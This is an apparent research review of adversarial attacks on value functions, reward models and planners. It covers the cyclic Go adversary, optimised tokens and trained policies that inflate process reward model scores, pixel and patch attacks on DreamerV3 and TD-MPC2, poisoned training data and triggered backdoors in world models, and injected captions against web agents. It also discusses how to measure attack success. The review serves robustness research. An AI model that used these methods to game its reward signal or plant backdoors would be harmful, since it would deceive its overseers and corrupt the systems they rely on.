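The fall in the adversary's win rate may have causes other than better judgment by KataGo. As KataGo searches more, the adversary predicts its moves less accurately, and KataGo might also build fewer loops. To test KataGo's judgment separately, the expert picked ten games that KataGo had lost using 1,600 visits, found the last position in each where it could still have won, and had KataGo search again from there with larger budgets. It preferred a winning move in 2 of the 10 positions at 5,000 visits,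 5 at 50,000, 7 at 250,000 and 8 at 500,000. So search corrects the error in many positions, at large but feasible budgets.

The researchers then took five lost positions from games in which KataGo had used 1 million visits and gave it 1 billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

The structure of the search may explain why KataGo's forecasts collapse suddenly, and why it misjudges some positions at one search budget but gets them right at a larger one. If KataGo's network gives the fatal move and the saving move a value of 0.99 each, the saving move has almost no room to rise, so the search can separate them only by lowering the value of the fatal move. That happens only when simulations go far enough down the right line to reach the capture of the loop. Those simulations need good moves for the adversary, but the search uses KataGo's own network to propose them, and the network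 gives low probability to surrounding a group that it rates as safe. The search therefore tries these moves late. Once it finds the capture, it directs more simulations there, because it assumes that the opponent will pick the move that is worst for KataGo, and the fatal move's average value drops quickly.

On this account, an attack's success depends on how far ahead the search must look to see the true outcome. For the passing trick, two moves are enough, because if KataGo passes and the adversary passes too, the game ends and the search uses the real score. Even with the more faithful forecast of KataGo's moves, the first adversary's win rate fell from 88% at 8 visits to 8% at 16. It had never trained against a victim that searched, which surely contributed to the drop. The cyclic adversary had trained against budgets of up to 131,072 visits, and its traps are deeper against stronger searches.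 In six of the 25 low-budget games, the capture came only 3 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it. At 10 million visits, the gap was always at least 5 moves. KataGo can also delay the capture with threats that the adversary must answer, and each threat pushes the capture deeper into the search tree.

Lan and colleagues' method for altering positions limits how much search an attack can survive. An attack counts only if the examiner, KataGo with 800 simulations, still gets the altered position right. A mistake that fools KataGo at 800 simulations can therefore qualify only where the hint corrects the examiner. The decline in their table shows that search helps, but their method would miss most of the errors that survive a deep search, which are the ones the cyclic attack exploits.

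The cyclic results may overstate how much search protects KataGo. The adversary lost 9 of its 50 games against KataGo with 1 million visits. In five of those, it reached a winning position but then made a mistake because it predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search. When it simulated KataGo's search instead, it found a correct move in all five. Simulating 10 visits was enough in two of them, while the hardest required 100,000. If it had won those five games, its win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%.

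## Optimised inputs and poisoned training data against learned scorers

The adversary that beats KataGo exploits its errors by playing legal moves. An attacker with white-box access to a scorer can change the input directly until the score is wrong, and one who can alter the training data or the weights can build errors into the scorer itself. Researchers have attacked process reward models, the value network of a game-playing agent, and planners that search with a learned model of their environment, but only the experiments on planners ran a search.

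### Tokens that raise a reasoning score

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested three PRMs that score the steps of mathematical solutions: Skywork with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen with 7 billion. They took flawed solutions to problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, and looked for one sequence of tokens $e$ that would raise the scores of a whole batch:

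$$\max_{e}\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(q,\tau)\in B} R(q,\tau\oplus e)\;-\;\lambda\,\Omega(e)$$

Here $B$ is the batch, $q$ a problem, $\tau$ a flawed solution to it, and $\tau\oplus e$ the solution with the tokens added. $R$ is the PRM's score for the whole solution.

A token is a word or part of a word, and gradient methods need something they can change gradually. The optimisation therefore works with $p_{i,v}$, the probability that position $i$ holds token $v$ of the vocabulary. Left to itself, it could reach a high score with a blend of many tokens that nobody can type. The last term in the objective prevents this by penalising entropy:

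$$\Omega(e) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{v} p_{i,v}\log p_{i,v}$$

The entropy is zero when all the probability at each position is on a single token, and grows as the probability spreads out. Tiwari and colleagues increased the weight $\lambda$ a thousandfold over 1,000 iterations, so the optimisation explored blends of tokens at first and converged on real tokens later.

The researchers optimised the tokens on eight solutions to 2024 problems, then added them to eight held-out solutions to 2025 problems.

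| PRM | Tokens | Score, 2024 problems | Score, 2025 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | none | 0.237 | 0.305 |
| | 50 | 0.576 | 0.529 |
| | 100 | 0.954 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | none | 0.287 | 0.320 |
| | 1 | 0.222 | 0.261 |
| | 50 | 0.352 | 0.389 |
| | 100 | 0.346 | 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | none | 0.658 | 0.287 |
| | 1 | 0.355 | 0.309 |
| | 50 | 0.354 | 0.282 |
| | 100 | 0.437 | 0.245 |

The attack clearly succeeds on Skywork-1.5B, and the optimised tokens work almost as well on new problems. They are mostly formatting and mathematical connectors such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The attack barely changes the larger Skywork model's scores, and it lowers Qwen's score on the problems used for optimisation. The paper's introduction says that 100 tokens push scores above 0.9, but this holds for only one of the three models.

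### Edits and trained policies

Other tests in the same study needed no gradients. Rewording, padding, shortening or reordering a solution should barely affect its score, and these edits changed the average by 0.04 or less. Presenting a solution without its problem lowered Qwen's average score by just 0.07 and Skywork-7B's by 0.20. Inserting false assumptions into the reasoning lowered the average by 0.78 for Qwen but 0.15 for Skywork. The results for solutions paired with the wrong problem are inconsistent. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalises the mismatch and Qwen mostly doesn't, but their table of averages shows a larger fall for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20).

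They also trained a small language model by reinforcement learning, with a PRM's score as its only reward. Against Skywork-1.5B, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. To see how much of the gain was style, they reworded the trained model's solutions to unseen problems without changing the mathematics. The average score, which had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 with training, fell to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain depended on wording. Against Qwen, the model learned to write only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", and the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps.

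The low accuracy is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters would solve few AIME problems under any reward. The rise in reward is still good evidence that the score can change independently of correctness.

### Does taking the minimum protect a scorer?

The Skywork models estimate the chance of eventual success, so Tiwari and colleagues use the last step's score as the score for the whole solution. The Qwen models identify the first error, so for them they use the lowest step score. They suggest that the attack on Qwen failed because raising one step's score lowers others, and the solution's score depends on the lowest.

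Against text added at the end, the minimum does give protection, and the reason is simple. A PRM scores step $i$ from the problem and the text up to that step, so nothing written later can change the score $r_i$. If the added tokens get a score $r_e$ of their own, the two rules give

$$R_{\text{last}} = r_e, \qquad R_{\min} = \min\big(r_1,\dots,r_n,r_e\big) \le \min\big(r_1,\dots,r_n\big)$$

Under the minimum, a suffix can never raise the score of a flawed solution. Under the last-step rule, the suffix determines the score entirely.

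Tiwari and colleagues put the tokens after the solution for Skywork, but their failed attack, on Qwen, put them between the problem and the solution, where they can influence every step. Taking the minimum step score makes the attack harder there, because all the low scores have to rise together, but it doesn't rule out success.

Their explanation also doesn't fit the size of the fall. A conflict between steps could stall the optimisation, but it could not lower the score from 0.658 to 0.355 with a single token, since an attacker who adds nothing keeps 0.658. More likely, almost any stray token before the solution lowers Qwen's score, and the optimisation recovers only part of the loss. The results for longer sequences fit this account. The region of high scores around 100 optimised tokens is almost four times as large as the region around 100 random ones, even though the optimised tokens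 still score lower than no tokens.

Skywork-7B uses the last-step rule and has the tokens in the most favourable position, yet one token lowers its score too, and 100 tokens add only 0.06. The results fit a difference in model size at least as well as a difference in aggregation. The trained policy also got a perfect score from Qwen under the minimum rule by writing a single step that contained nothing to mark wrong; with only one step, the minimum and last-step scores are the same.

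Qwen's resistance in the table therefore mostly reflects the attack used. Scoring the same solutions under both rules, with the tokens in the same place, would separate the effect of the rule from that of the model.

### What inflated scores would do in a search over reasoning steps

Tiwari and colleagues did not run a search, so the effects on search described here are inference. An attacker first needs a way to get the tokens into the reasoning. In a search over solutions, the policy model writes every step, so an outsider cannot edit the steps directly, as a seller can edit a listing on a website. The tokens could get in through a problem statement that tells the model to end its steps with them, through retrieved text that the model copies, or through a policy model that someone has trained against the scorer.

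Suppose Skywork-1.5B scores four partial solutions at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and the search keeps the top two. If the optimised tokens appear only in the lowest-scoring solution and raise its score to 0.92, the search keeps it and drops the one at 0.6. If they appear in all four, all the scores end up near the top of the scale, and differences of a few hundredths decide which two the search keeps. The measurements cover only flawed solutions, so it is unknown how much the tokens would raise the score of a correct one.

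Under the last-step rule, the inflated score may not last. When the search extends the solution, the new step's score replaces the old one, and the tokens are now in the middle of the text, a position that Tiwari and colleagues did not test on Skywork. The branch might be selected in one round but not the next unless its later steps also contain the tokens. A search that picks among finished solutions by score is more vulnerable, because the tokens only have to raise the score once, at the end.

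The minimum rule has the opposite weakness. If a correct branch has step scores of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 and an attacker gets the next step scored at 0.1, every continuation of that branch scores 0.1 or less, so the search will probably never return to it. Qwen's score for a flawed solution fell from 0.658 to 0.355 with one token, which suggests that lowering scores may be easy, though this example doesn't show that it is as easy for a correct solution.

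The empty sentence that Qwen rewards would mislead a search even without an attacker. A correct ten-step solution whose steps score between 0.8 and 1 has a minimum in that range, while a branch of harmless filler stays at 1.0. A best-first search would keep extending the filler until its budget ran out, unless another rule rewarded progress.

### Images that lower a critic's estimate

DreamerV3 is an agent that learns to act from images and scores states with a value network, called the critic. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacks this critic. The attacker knows the agent's parameters and can change each pixel value in every frame by up to 24/255.

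DreamerV3's critic outputs probabilities for a row of bins, sorted from low value to high. The attack lowers the average bin number,

$$v(o) = \sum_k k\,p_k(o)$$

where $p_k(o)$ is the probability of bin $k$ given the image $o$. Any change that shifts probability towards lower bins reduces this number, so the attacker doesn't have to convert bins into actual values.

Before the attack, Wang and colleagues run the agent undisturbed for 200 steps. They then compute such a change separately for each of 600 frames, using the same projected gradient descent as the captioner attack on web agents. A frame has 64 × 64 pixels in three colours, so each change is a list of 12,288 numbers. Singular value decomposition finds the directions that account for most of the variation among the 600 lists. The attack keeps the top 32, which according to the paper account for over 95% of the variation, measured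 by squared size.

During the attack, the change to frame $t$ is a mixture of these 32 patterns:

$$\delta_t = V\alpha_t, \qquad \alpha_t = 0.75\,\alpha_{t-1} + 0.25\,\alpha_t^{*}$$

The columns of $V$ are the patterns, and $\alpha_t^{*}$ holds their 32 weights for the current frame, computed with eight gradient steps. Averaging these with the previous weights makes the pattern change slowly, so it is harder to notice. Wang and colleagues also argue that the agent's memory tends to smooth out changes that flicker from frame to frame.

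In a simulated walking task, the attack reduced the agent's reward from 952 to 704, or 26%. The best competing attack, which added a fixed pattern to every frame, reduced it by 23%. The 27-point difference is an average over five episodes with no reported spread, so the ranking of the two is uncertain. The margin was much larger in the game Pong, where the attack reduced the score from 21 to 3 and the best competing attack reduced it to 7. But every average reported for Pong is a whole number, which is unlikely if each covers five episodes, so there is some doubt about how many runs were averaged.

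DreamerV3 does not search when it acts. During training, an actor network learns from futures that the agent's model generates and the critic scores. During play, the actor picks each action from the agent's internal state without using the critic, so the critic's lowered estimate cannot cause the loss of reward. The two networks share that internal state as input, and an image change that lowers the critic's estimate evidently also leads the actor to choose worse actions. In this report's terms, the attack has the objective of a value attack but the effect of a policy attack.

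A comparison in the paper supports this reading. An attack that could use all 12,288 numbers instead of 32 patterns, without smoothing, reduced reward by only 13%. This unrestricted attack could copy any mixture of the patterns, so it should be able to lower the critic's estimate at least as far in any one frame. Removing only the smoothing reduced reward by 27%, so smoothing does not explain the difference. Wang and colleagues do not report how far the estimate fell in either case.

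If DreamerV3 chose actions by search, it would compare the critic's estimates for the states that different actions lead to. A change that lowered all of them equally would cancel out. An attacker would do better to target a difference, for instance by minimising

$$V(s'_{\text{best}}) - V(s'_{\text{target}})$$

where the two states are those that follow the best action and the attacker's preferred one. A false estimate would then act on the choice directly. Wang and colleagues' objective contains no such comparison, so their 26% says little about how a searching agent would fare.

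### Planners that search with a learned model

Many robot-control agents search without building a tree. They sample several hundred action sequences, use a world model to predict where each would lead, and score the predictions. They then sample new sequences close to the best ones and repeat. After several rounds, the agent carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again from the new observation. This is model predictive control, and the most common sampling scheme is the cross-entropy method (CEM). The scores still decide the action, even though no value estimates pass from child to parent as they would in a tree.

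*Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022) introduced TD-MPC, which scores a sequence of $H$ actions by the rewards it predicts along the way plus a value estimate for the end:

$$\phi = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t R(z_t,a_t) + \gamma^H Q(z_H,a_H)$$

Here $z_t$ is the predicted internal state, $a_t$ the action and $\gamma$ the discount factor. With a horizon of three actions, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a constant reward, the value estimate makes up about 97% of the total.

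*TRAP* (Duan, Zhang and Luo, 2026) tests a small optimised patch, covering about 9% of the input image, against TD-MPC2, the successor to TD-MPC, and against DreamerV3. The paper calls this a backdoor, but the attack does not change the models' weights. On TD-MPC2, the patch lowered the return in the walking task by 92%, from 951 to 73, while a random patch lowered it by 2%. The optimised patch lowered the return by 98% in a running task and by almost 100% in a hopping task. On DreamerV3, it lowered the return by 18.5% in the walking task and 23% in the running task.

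These figures suggest that an agent that plans at every step is more vulnerable than one that acts without search, but they don't prove it, because the two agents differ in much besides the planner. TD-MPC2 also learns an ordinary policy, which its planner uses to suggest some of the action sequences. Comparing the full agent with that policy acting alone under the same patch would isolate the effect of the search.

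The figures also do not show that a false value estimate did the damage. Every imagined future starts from the patched image, so the predicted states and rewards may be wrong as well. The attack's objective does not compare futures with one another. Within each future, it lowers the scores of the steps that scored highest without the patch. Duan and colleagues nevertheless describe it as an attack on the ranking of futures, reasoning that lowering all scores equally would change nothing. The ranking does change a great deal, presumably because some futures lose more than others.

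An attack on the goal image comes closer to isolating the score. LeWorldModel, another planner that uses CEM, receives a picture of the desired outcome and minimises

$$C(a_{1:H}) = \lVert \hat z_H(a_{1:H}) - z_g\rVert^2$$

where $\hat z_H$ is the predicted final state and $z_g$ the encoded goal picture. Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, tested it on a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. They first draw a scene with the block in the wrong place and encode it. They then alter the real goal picture by at most 4/255 per pixel value until its encoding matches.

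The planner's success rate over 300 episodes fell from 87% to 32%, while random noise of twice the size had almost no effect. The attack doesn't alter the camera image, so the model's prediction for any given sequence of actions stays the same and only the score attached to it changes. This is the clearest case here of a corrupted score misdirecting a running search, although the scorer is a distance measure rather than a trained value network.

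More search should not help against this attack and would probably make the outcome worse. A deep enough search can reveal that KataGo's group is lost, because the rules of Go eventually determine the true result. LeWorldModel's search, however, has no access to the true goal. More samples would help it find actions that bring the block closer to the false position, and each new round of planning starts with the same altered picture.

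Planners of this kind can also exploit errors in their own models without an attacker. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) finds that CEM and a related sampling method sometimes choose plans that look good only because the world model is wrong about them. It cites earlier work in which the true return fell from one planning round to the next while the predicted return stayed high. This is the optimiser's curse with thousands of candidates, and an attacker who adds a few more errors makes it worse. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) makes the general point that whoever controls a world model's predictions can make a planner optimise the wrong objective.

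There seem to be no published attacks on MuZero, which runs Monte Carlo tree search inside a learned model. It would be an informative target because, unlike AlphaZero, which computes each future position from the rules, it computes every future state from its encoding of the current observation. If an attacker distorted that encoding, the error could reach every state in the tree, as Lan and colleagues' extra stones do in Go.

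### Poisoned data and backdoored models

An attacker who corrupts training doesn't need access to the agent's inputs later. The best evidence from agents running a search concerns attacks on the world model, not on the value function that scores its predictions. The effect on the planner is similar, because even an accurate value function gives an action the wrong score if the world model predicts the wrong state.

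In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) poisoned the data used to fine-tune TD-MPC2. Each of the 5,000 records contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The attacker may alter only the next state, in 10% of the records.

They first look for a harmful world model, one that leads the agent to low returns but stays close to the true dynamics. They then choose the false next states so that ordinary fine-tuning moves the victim's model towards the harmful one. For this they minimise

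$$(1-\alpha)\big[1-\cos(G_{\text{real}},G_{\text{target}})\big] + \alpha\sum_i\big(\lVert\tilde s'_i-s'_i\rVert-\lVert P(s_i,a_i)-s'_i\rVert\big)^2$$

$G_{\text{real}}$ is the direction in which the poisoned data push the model's parameters, and $G_{\text{target}}$ is the direction that leads to the harmful model. The second term makes each false next state $\tilde s'_i$ about as far from the true one $s'_i$ as the clean model's prediction $P(s_i,a_i)$ is, so the poison resembles normal prediction error. In most of the tests $\alpha$ was 0.9, which puts most of the weight on concealment.

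The planner then ran as usual, comparing 512 imagined futures of three actions each. These are its average returns on five of the twelve tasks.

| Task | Clean | Random poison | Optimised poison | Harmful model installed directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog run | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 |
| Humanoid walk | 868 | 826 | 775 | 307 |
| Cheetah run | 838 | 830 | 806 | 389 |
| Push | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 1,464 |
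| Stack cube | 170 | 137 | 141 | 106 |

The optimised poison lowered returns by 4% to 25% across all twelve tasks. On the last two tasks in the table, random changes did at least as much harm, so the optimisation isn't always worth the effort. The last column shows that far more damaging models exist than those the poisoned data produced. Hu and colleagues report stronger effects when they give concealment less weight, and weaker ones when the same number of poisoned records is spread through a larger data set.

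A supplier of pretrained models has more control, since they can train the whole model. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who downloads a world model and builds an agent on it with clean data. The model is backdoored and behaves normally until a trigger, such as a small red patch, appears in the image.

In the version for DreamerV3, the attacker trains the model to encode any image containing the trigger as a single internal state, the anchor. From there, the attacker's chosen action leads back to the anchor, while other actions lead to a low-value state that is hard to leave. The user then trains a new reward predictor, actor and critic. The actor learns that only the attacker's action is safe at the anchor, although neither it nor the critic has seen the trigger. The critic is trained normally, but it learns values for futures that the attacker designed.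 The finished agent acts without search.

A planner has no actor to attack in this way, so Riaño and colleagues built a second version of the attack for LeWorldModel, which chooses actions by search. CEM compares whole action sequences over several rounds, so changing the predicted outcome of one action isn't enough. The attacker therefore trains the model using a smooth approximation of CEM, which makes it possible to compute how each weight affects the sequence finally selected. In the strongest settings across the two versions, the trigger produced the attacker's action at every step, while the agents kept at least about 75% of their success on clean tasks.

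Neither study poisons a value network or a reward model directly, so how far false labels would spread through one can only be inferred from the training rules. In Ren and colleagues' robot planner, an attacker who relabels a failed 50-decision attempt as a success would change all of that attempt's training targets from 0 to between about 0.6 and 1.

Mendes and Ritter's training rule uses the highest estimate among the states that can follow. An inflated estimate raises the target of any preceding state for which it is now the highest, and further rounds of training can carry the error back another step. A deflated estimate changes a target only if it was the highest before, and the second-highest estimate then limits the drop. Poisoning that makes bad pages look good would therefore probably spread further through such a value function than poisoning that makes good pages look bad.

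## Measuring whether an attack has succeeded

Researchers have variously called an attack successful when a score rose, a program played a losing move, an agent did what a seller wanted, or a robot's reward fell. An attack often achieves one of these outcomes without the others. Suppose an agent's value function scores the cheapest red Toyota at 0.70, a slightly more expensive one at 0.66, and the attacker's van at 0.20. The agent picks the vehicle with the highest score, and the attacker wants it to pick the van.

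| Effect of the attack | Shift in the score | Chosen action | Attacker's goal | User's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the van to 0.65 | 0.45 | Same | Missed | Done |
| Lowers the cheapest Toyota to 0.65 | 0.05 | Different | Missed | Failed |
| Raises the van to 0.75 | 0.55 | Different | Reached | Failed |

The smallest of these shifts makes the agent fail the user without helping the attacker. The agent can also achieve the attacker's goal and still complete the user's task. If the attacker only wants a friendly comment on the van's page, the agent can post it and then find the right Toyota.

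Most of the experiments described so far measured one or two of these quantities. Experiments with attacks on process reward models measured the shift in the score, Lan and colleagues measured false values and bad moves, Wu and colleagues measured how often the agent reached the attacker's goal, and experiments with attacks on robot planners measured lost reward. Because these measures differ, the attacks can't be ranked by comparing their percentages. *PACE* (2026), a paper on a defence for agents that use tools, doesn't pool attack success even across benchmarks of the same general kind, because each defines success differently.

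Wu and colleagues also report a benign success rate, which is how often the agent completes the user's task when nobody attacks it. Neither this rate nor the ASR measures how often the agent completes the user's task during an attack. *ASPI* (2026), a study of planted instructions, records both whether the agent did what the user asked and whether it did what the attacker wanted, for every task and condition.

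### Tracing an attack through the agent

An overall ASR doesn't reveal which component let the attack through. Wu and colleagues' agent graph, which has a node for each component and an edge for each output that one component passes to another, helps to locate it. Let $c$ be the output that passes along an edge $e$ in one run, such as a caption or an action. Its adversarial influence, $\text{AdvIn}(c)$, is the highest attack success rate that any later components could produce from $c$ if the attacker did not attack them too. The weight of the edge is the average over runs:

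$$\lambda(e) = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_e}\big[\text{AdvIn}(c)\big]$$

where $p_e$ is the distribution of outputs on that edge, given whatever the attacker has done earlier in the graph. In an environment without randomness, $\text{AdvIn}(c)$ is either 0 or 1. A caption counts as 1 if a policy model that followed it perfectly would reach the attacker's goal, and an action counts as 1 if it leads there.

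In Wu and colleagues' illustration, 80% of captions direct the policy model to pursue the attacker's goal, and the policy model follows half of those captions. The edge into the policy model has a weight of 0.8, because a model that followed every caption would reach the goal in 80% of runs. The edge out of it has a weight of 0.4, because only 40% of the actions lead to the goal and no later component can change that. A drop in weight across a component means that the component blocks adversarial influence, and here the policy model blocks half of it. Adding a component that reads the attacked page adds an edge of weight 1, so the weight can rise after that component.

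The weights can show differences between attacks that are not visible in the ASR. The captioner attack on GPT-4o had a weight of 0.92 before the policy model and 0.31 after it. When GPT-4o wrote the captions itself and the attacker altered the picture using CLIP, the weights were 0.38 and 0.19. The CLIP attack had the lower ASR because it produced fewer false captions, but GPT-4o acted on about half of them, compared with a third for the captioner attack. This may be because the CLIP attack's target texts are plain descriptions such as "a red chair", whereas many of the captioner texts are instructions that begin with a sentence in capital letters.

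For the reflexion agent, the weights show where the damage comes from when both the policy model and the evaluator are misled. With a true caption, the evaluator accepted harmful first attempts in 18% of runs, and harmful second attempts added 7%. With a false caption, it accepted harmful first attempts in 21% of runs, so second attempts must account for the other 15% of the 36% total. Most of the increase therefore came from second attempts. The evaluator's critiques pushed the agent towards the attacker's goal in 6% of runs with a false caption and in none with a true one.

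Applied strictly, the definition also suggests that an accurate value function blocks a larger share of attacks than the published comparison implies. Wu and colleagues compare the 31% ASR of the agent without search with the 26% of the search agent whose value function was given a true caption. But the search can choose only from three proposals, and the weight of that edge is the share of runs in which at least one of them leads to the attacker's goal. This share must be at least 38%, since the search reached the goal that often when its value function was misled. If each task were a single decision, the accurate value function would have blocked at least three in ten of the attacks that reached it, rather than the one in six implied by the published comparison. The estimate is less reliable for longer tasks, where a misled value function also takes the agent to different pages.

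Edge weights are less informative about a component that the search queries many times. Imagine two value functions that each give a false high score to 10% of pages, in a search that scores 20 pages per task. If the first misjudges every page in some tasks and none in the rest, 10% of tasks contain a false score, but if the second makes its errors independently, 88% of tasks contain at least one. An edge weight averaged over calls is the same for both, although a search that stops at the first high score would be far more vulnerable with the second.

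A score of 0.75 leads the agent to the attacker's page only if no rival scores higher. Wu and colleagues define adversarial observations, actions, captions and critiques, but not adversarial value estimates. They also point out that a measured weight stays valid when later components change, as long as the earlier ones stay the same. This does not hold in a deeper search, because the value function's scores determine which pages the policy model reads next.

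### How much effort it takes to win

An attack success rate (ASR) measures an attack against one agent at one setting. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) propose three broader standards for Go programs, which they also intend for other agents.

Human robustness rules out failures that a person would avoid. Suppose an observer who knows everything about the situation can hand some of the system's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The system is human-robust if there are no decisions on which that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits, such as a Go beginner avoiding a trap only because they waste moves capturing stones that are already dead. KataGo fails this standard against the cyclic attack because an amateur would save the loop of stones that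 the attack captures.

The same standard separates two kinds of attack on a web agent. A person who looks at the altered photograph sees an ordinary car, so an agent that acts on the false caption fails. But a person may well believe a false mileage in a seller's description, so an agent that believes it has not necessarily done worse than a person.

Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games while using no more computation per move than the victim. Researchers can only find upper limits on it, because an untried attack might need less. One upper limit for a 50% win rate is the computation needed to retrain the victim from scratch, though an attacker who has the victim's parameters can copy it without any training. The cyclic adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days to train, a tenth of what its victim took, and won 97% of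 games against the victim searching with 4,096 visits. After 164 GPU-days, less than 1% of the victim's training computation, an early version from the same run could beat the victim when the victim played without search. If that version searched with its usual 600 visits, it used more computation per move than the victim and doesn't strictly fit the definition, but the result still shows how much the computation needed for an attack depends on the victim's search.

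Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the victim's results improve as it searches more. Researchers measure it by keeping the adversary fixed and plotting its win rate as the victim's visits increase. More search improves a program's play against any opponent, so a falling curve alone doesn't show robustness. Tseng and colleagues therefore also plot the win rate of a copy of the victim with a fixed search budget. If the adversary's win rate falls more slowly than the copy's, extra search helps the victim less against the attack than against ordinary strong play.

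Plotting win rate against search also keeps a single setting from misleading the reader. Without search, the passing trick and the cyclic attack on KataGo look equally strong, but only the cyclic attack still works when KataGo searches heavily. Between 4,096 and 10 million visits, each doubling of KataGo's search cut the cyclic adversary's odds of winning by about a fifth on average. This estimate is rough because the 72% win rate at 10 million visits comes from 50 games, with a 95% interval of about 58% to 84%. Tseng and colleagues draw such intervals around all their curves. No such curve exists for web agents, only results from the one search setting that Wu and colleagues attacked.

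### Is a rise from 31% to 38% real?

Suppose both of those rates come from 200 tasks and that all the outcomes are independent. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.31\times 0.69}{200}+\frac{0.38\times 0.62}{200}}\approx 0.047$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 9.3 points, so the 95% interval for the 7-point rise runs from about −2 to +16. The data are compatible with search making no difference and with search making the agent far more vulnerable. The 12-point gap between search agents with an accurate value function and those with a misled one is better supported, with an interval of about 3 to 21 points. A misled value function alone was enough in 8% of runs, with an interval of about 5% to 13%.

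The calculation treats the two agents as if they had faced different tasks. If both faced the same ones, a paired comparison can be much more precise, because some tasks are easy to attack and others hard, and this variation affects both agents alike. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing wherever possible and gives the standard error as

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\rho}$$

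where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two agents' results across tasks. Here a correlation above about 0.43 would move the whole interval above zero. That is plausible, since both agents used the same policy model and read the same false captions.

The precision depends on how many tasks had different outcomes for the two agents. A rise from 62 successful attacks to 76 could come about in any of these ways:

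| Attack works only with search | Attack works only without search | 95% interval for the rise | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 tasks | 8 tasks | 2 to 12 points | 0.02 |
| 32 tasks | 18 tasks | 0 to 14 points | 0.06 |
| 52 tasks | 38 tasks | −2 to 16 points | 0.17 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which leaves out tasks where both agents got the same result and tests whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would. Its approximate statistic is $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$, where $b$ and $c$ are the counts in the first two columns. The bottom row is roughly what we would expect if the agents' outcomes were unrelated, and its interval matches the unpaired one. We can't tell from the two published rates which row is closest to the truth.

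Wang (2025) offers a shortcut for such cases in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Across many benchmarks and pairs of models, the standard error of a paired difference was about as large as that of a single model's score. If this also held for attacks, the interval would run from about 0.5 to 13.5 points, narrowly excluding zero. But Wang's data cover correct answers to ordinary questions, so the rule may not apply to attacks.

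Repeating each task would narrow the interval further, because part of the noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. In Wang's example, a coding test of 164 problems can detect a difference of 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging over repeated runs.

Wu and colleagues reduced randomness differently, by setting the models' temperature to 0, which makes a model pick its most probable output. Miller advises against this. In one of his examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across true-or-false questions. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. A single run is no more precise than one at the normal temperature, and repeating it doesn't help. At the normal temperature, four runs per question would halve the variance.

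All these intervals may be too narrow, because tasks that share a website, a listing or a template for the attacker's goal are not independent. When Miller accounted for groups of related questions, the standard error tripled on one reading test and barely changed on another. If the standard error grew by half here, the unpaired interval would widen to −7 to +21 points. *PACE* accounts for this by resampling whole groups when several attacks share a task.

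### What a collection of failures can certify

A low attack success rate (ASR) may only mean that the attacker tried the wrong attacks, so researchers also search for many different ways to fool a scorer. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) use an algorithm that sorts attacks into 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds of edit and five sizes, and keeps the strongest attack in each. The algorithm creates new attacks by changing the kind or size of a stored one and applying it to a correct solution.

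The strength of an edit $\tau$ to a solution $x$ is its exploit gain:

$$\ell(x,\tau)=\mathbf{1}\{x\text{ correct},\ \tau(x)\text{ wrong}\}\times\big[S(\tau(x))-S(x)\big]_+$$

Here $S$ is the PRM's score for the whole solution, the first factor is 1 if the edit makes a correct answer wrong and 0 otherwise, and the brackets turn negative differences into 0. An edit therefore counts as an exploit only if it makes a correct answer wrong and raises the score.

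The size of the shift matters as well as the number of exploits. On 107 school mathematics problems, with each solution scored by the average of its step scores, the search found 44 exploits against a Qwen PRM and 645 against an RLHFlow PRM. However, the largest gain was 0.294 on Qwen and only 0.005 on RLHFlow, and a gain of 0.005 would rarely change a tree search's choice. Even on Qwen, the share of problems with an exploit falls from 17% to 8% if the gain has to exceed 0.05, and to 3% if it has to exceed 0.2.

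A count of zero exploits also needs checking. Shihab and Afrin's test of a Skywork process reward model found no exploits because their program failed to read the model's scores and returned zero every time. They exclude this run from their results.

Shihab and Afrin distinguish three kinds of coverage for an archive of attacks: the share of cells in which the search tried an attack, the share in which it found an exploit, and the share in which someone has established an upper limit on the remaining gain. Only the third supports a guarantee, so finding and fixing failures in nearly every cell does not show that a scorer is nearly safe. If a share $\rho$ of cells has a limit of $\varepsilon$, then the gain can exceed $\varepsilon$ in at most a share $1-\rho$ of cells. This also limits the average gain over all cells, provided that the gains in the other cells have known limits too.

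It doesn't measure how bad the worst cell is. If every cell starts out equally bad and developers fix all but one, the worst case hasn't improved. Shihab and Afrin demonstrated this on an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities, where the worst cell starts at 1 and fixing a cell lowers its severity to about 0.02.

| Share of cells fixed | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 |
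| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
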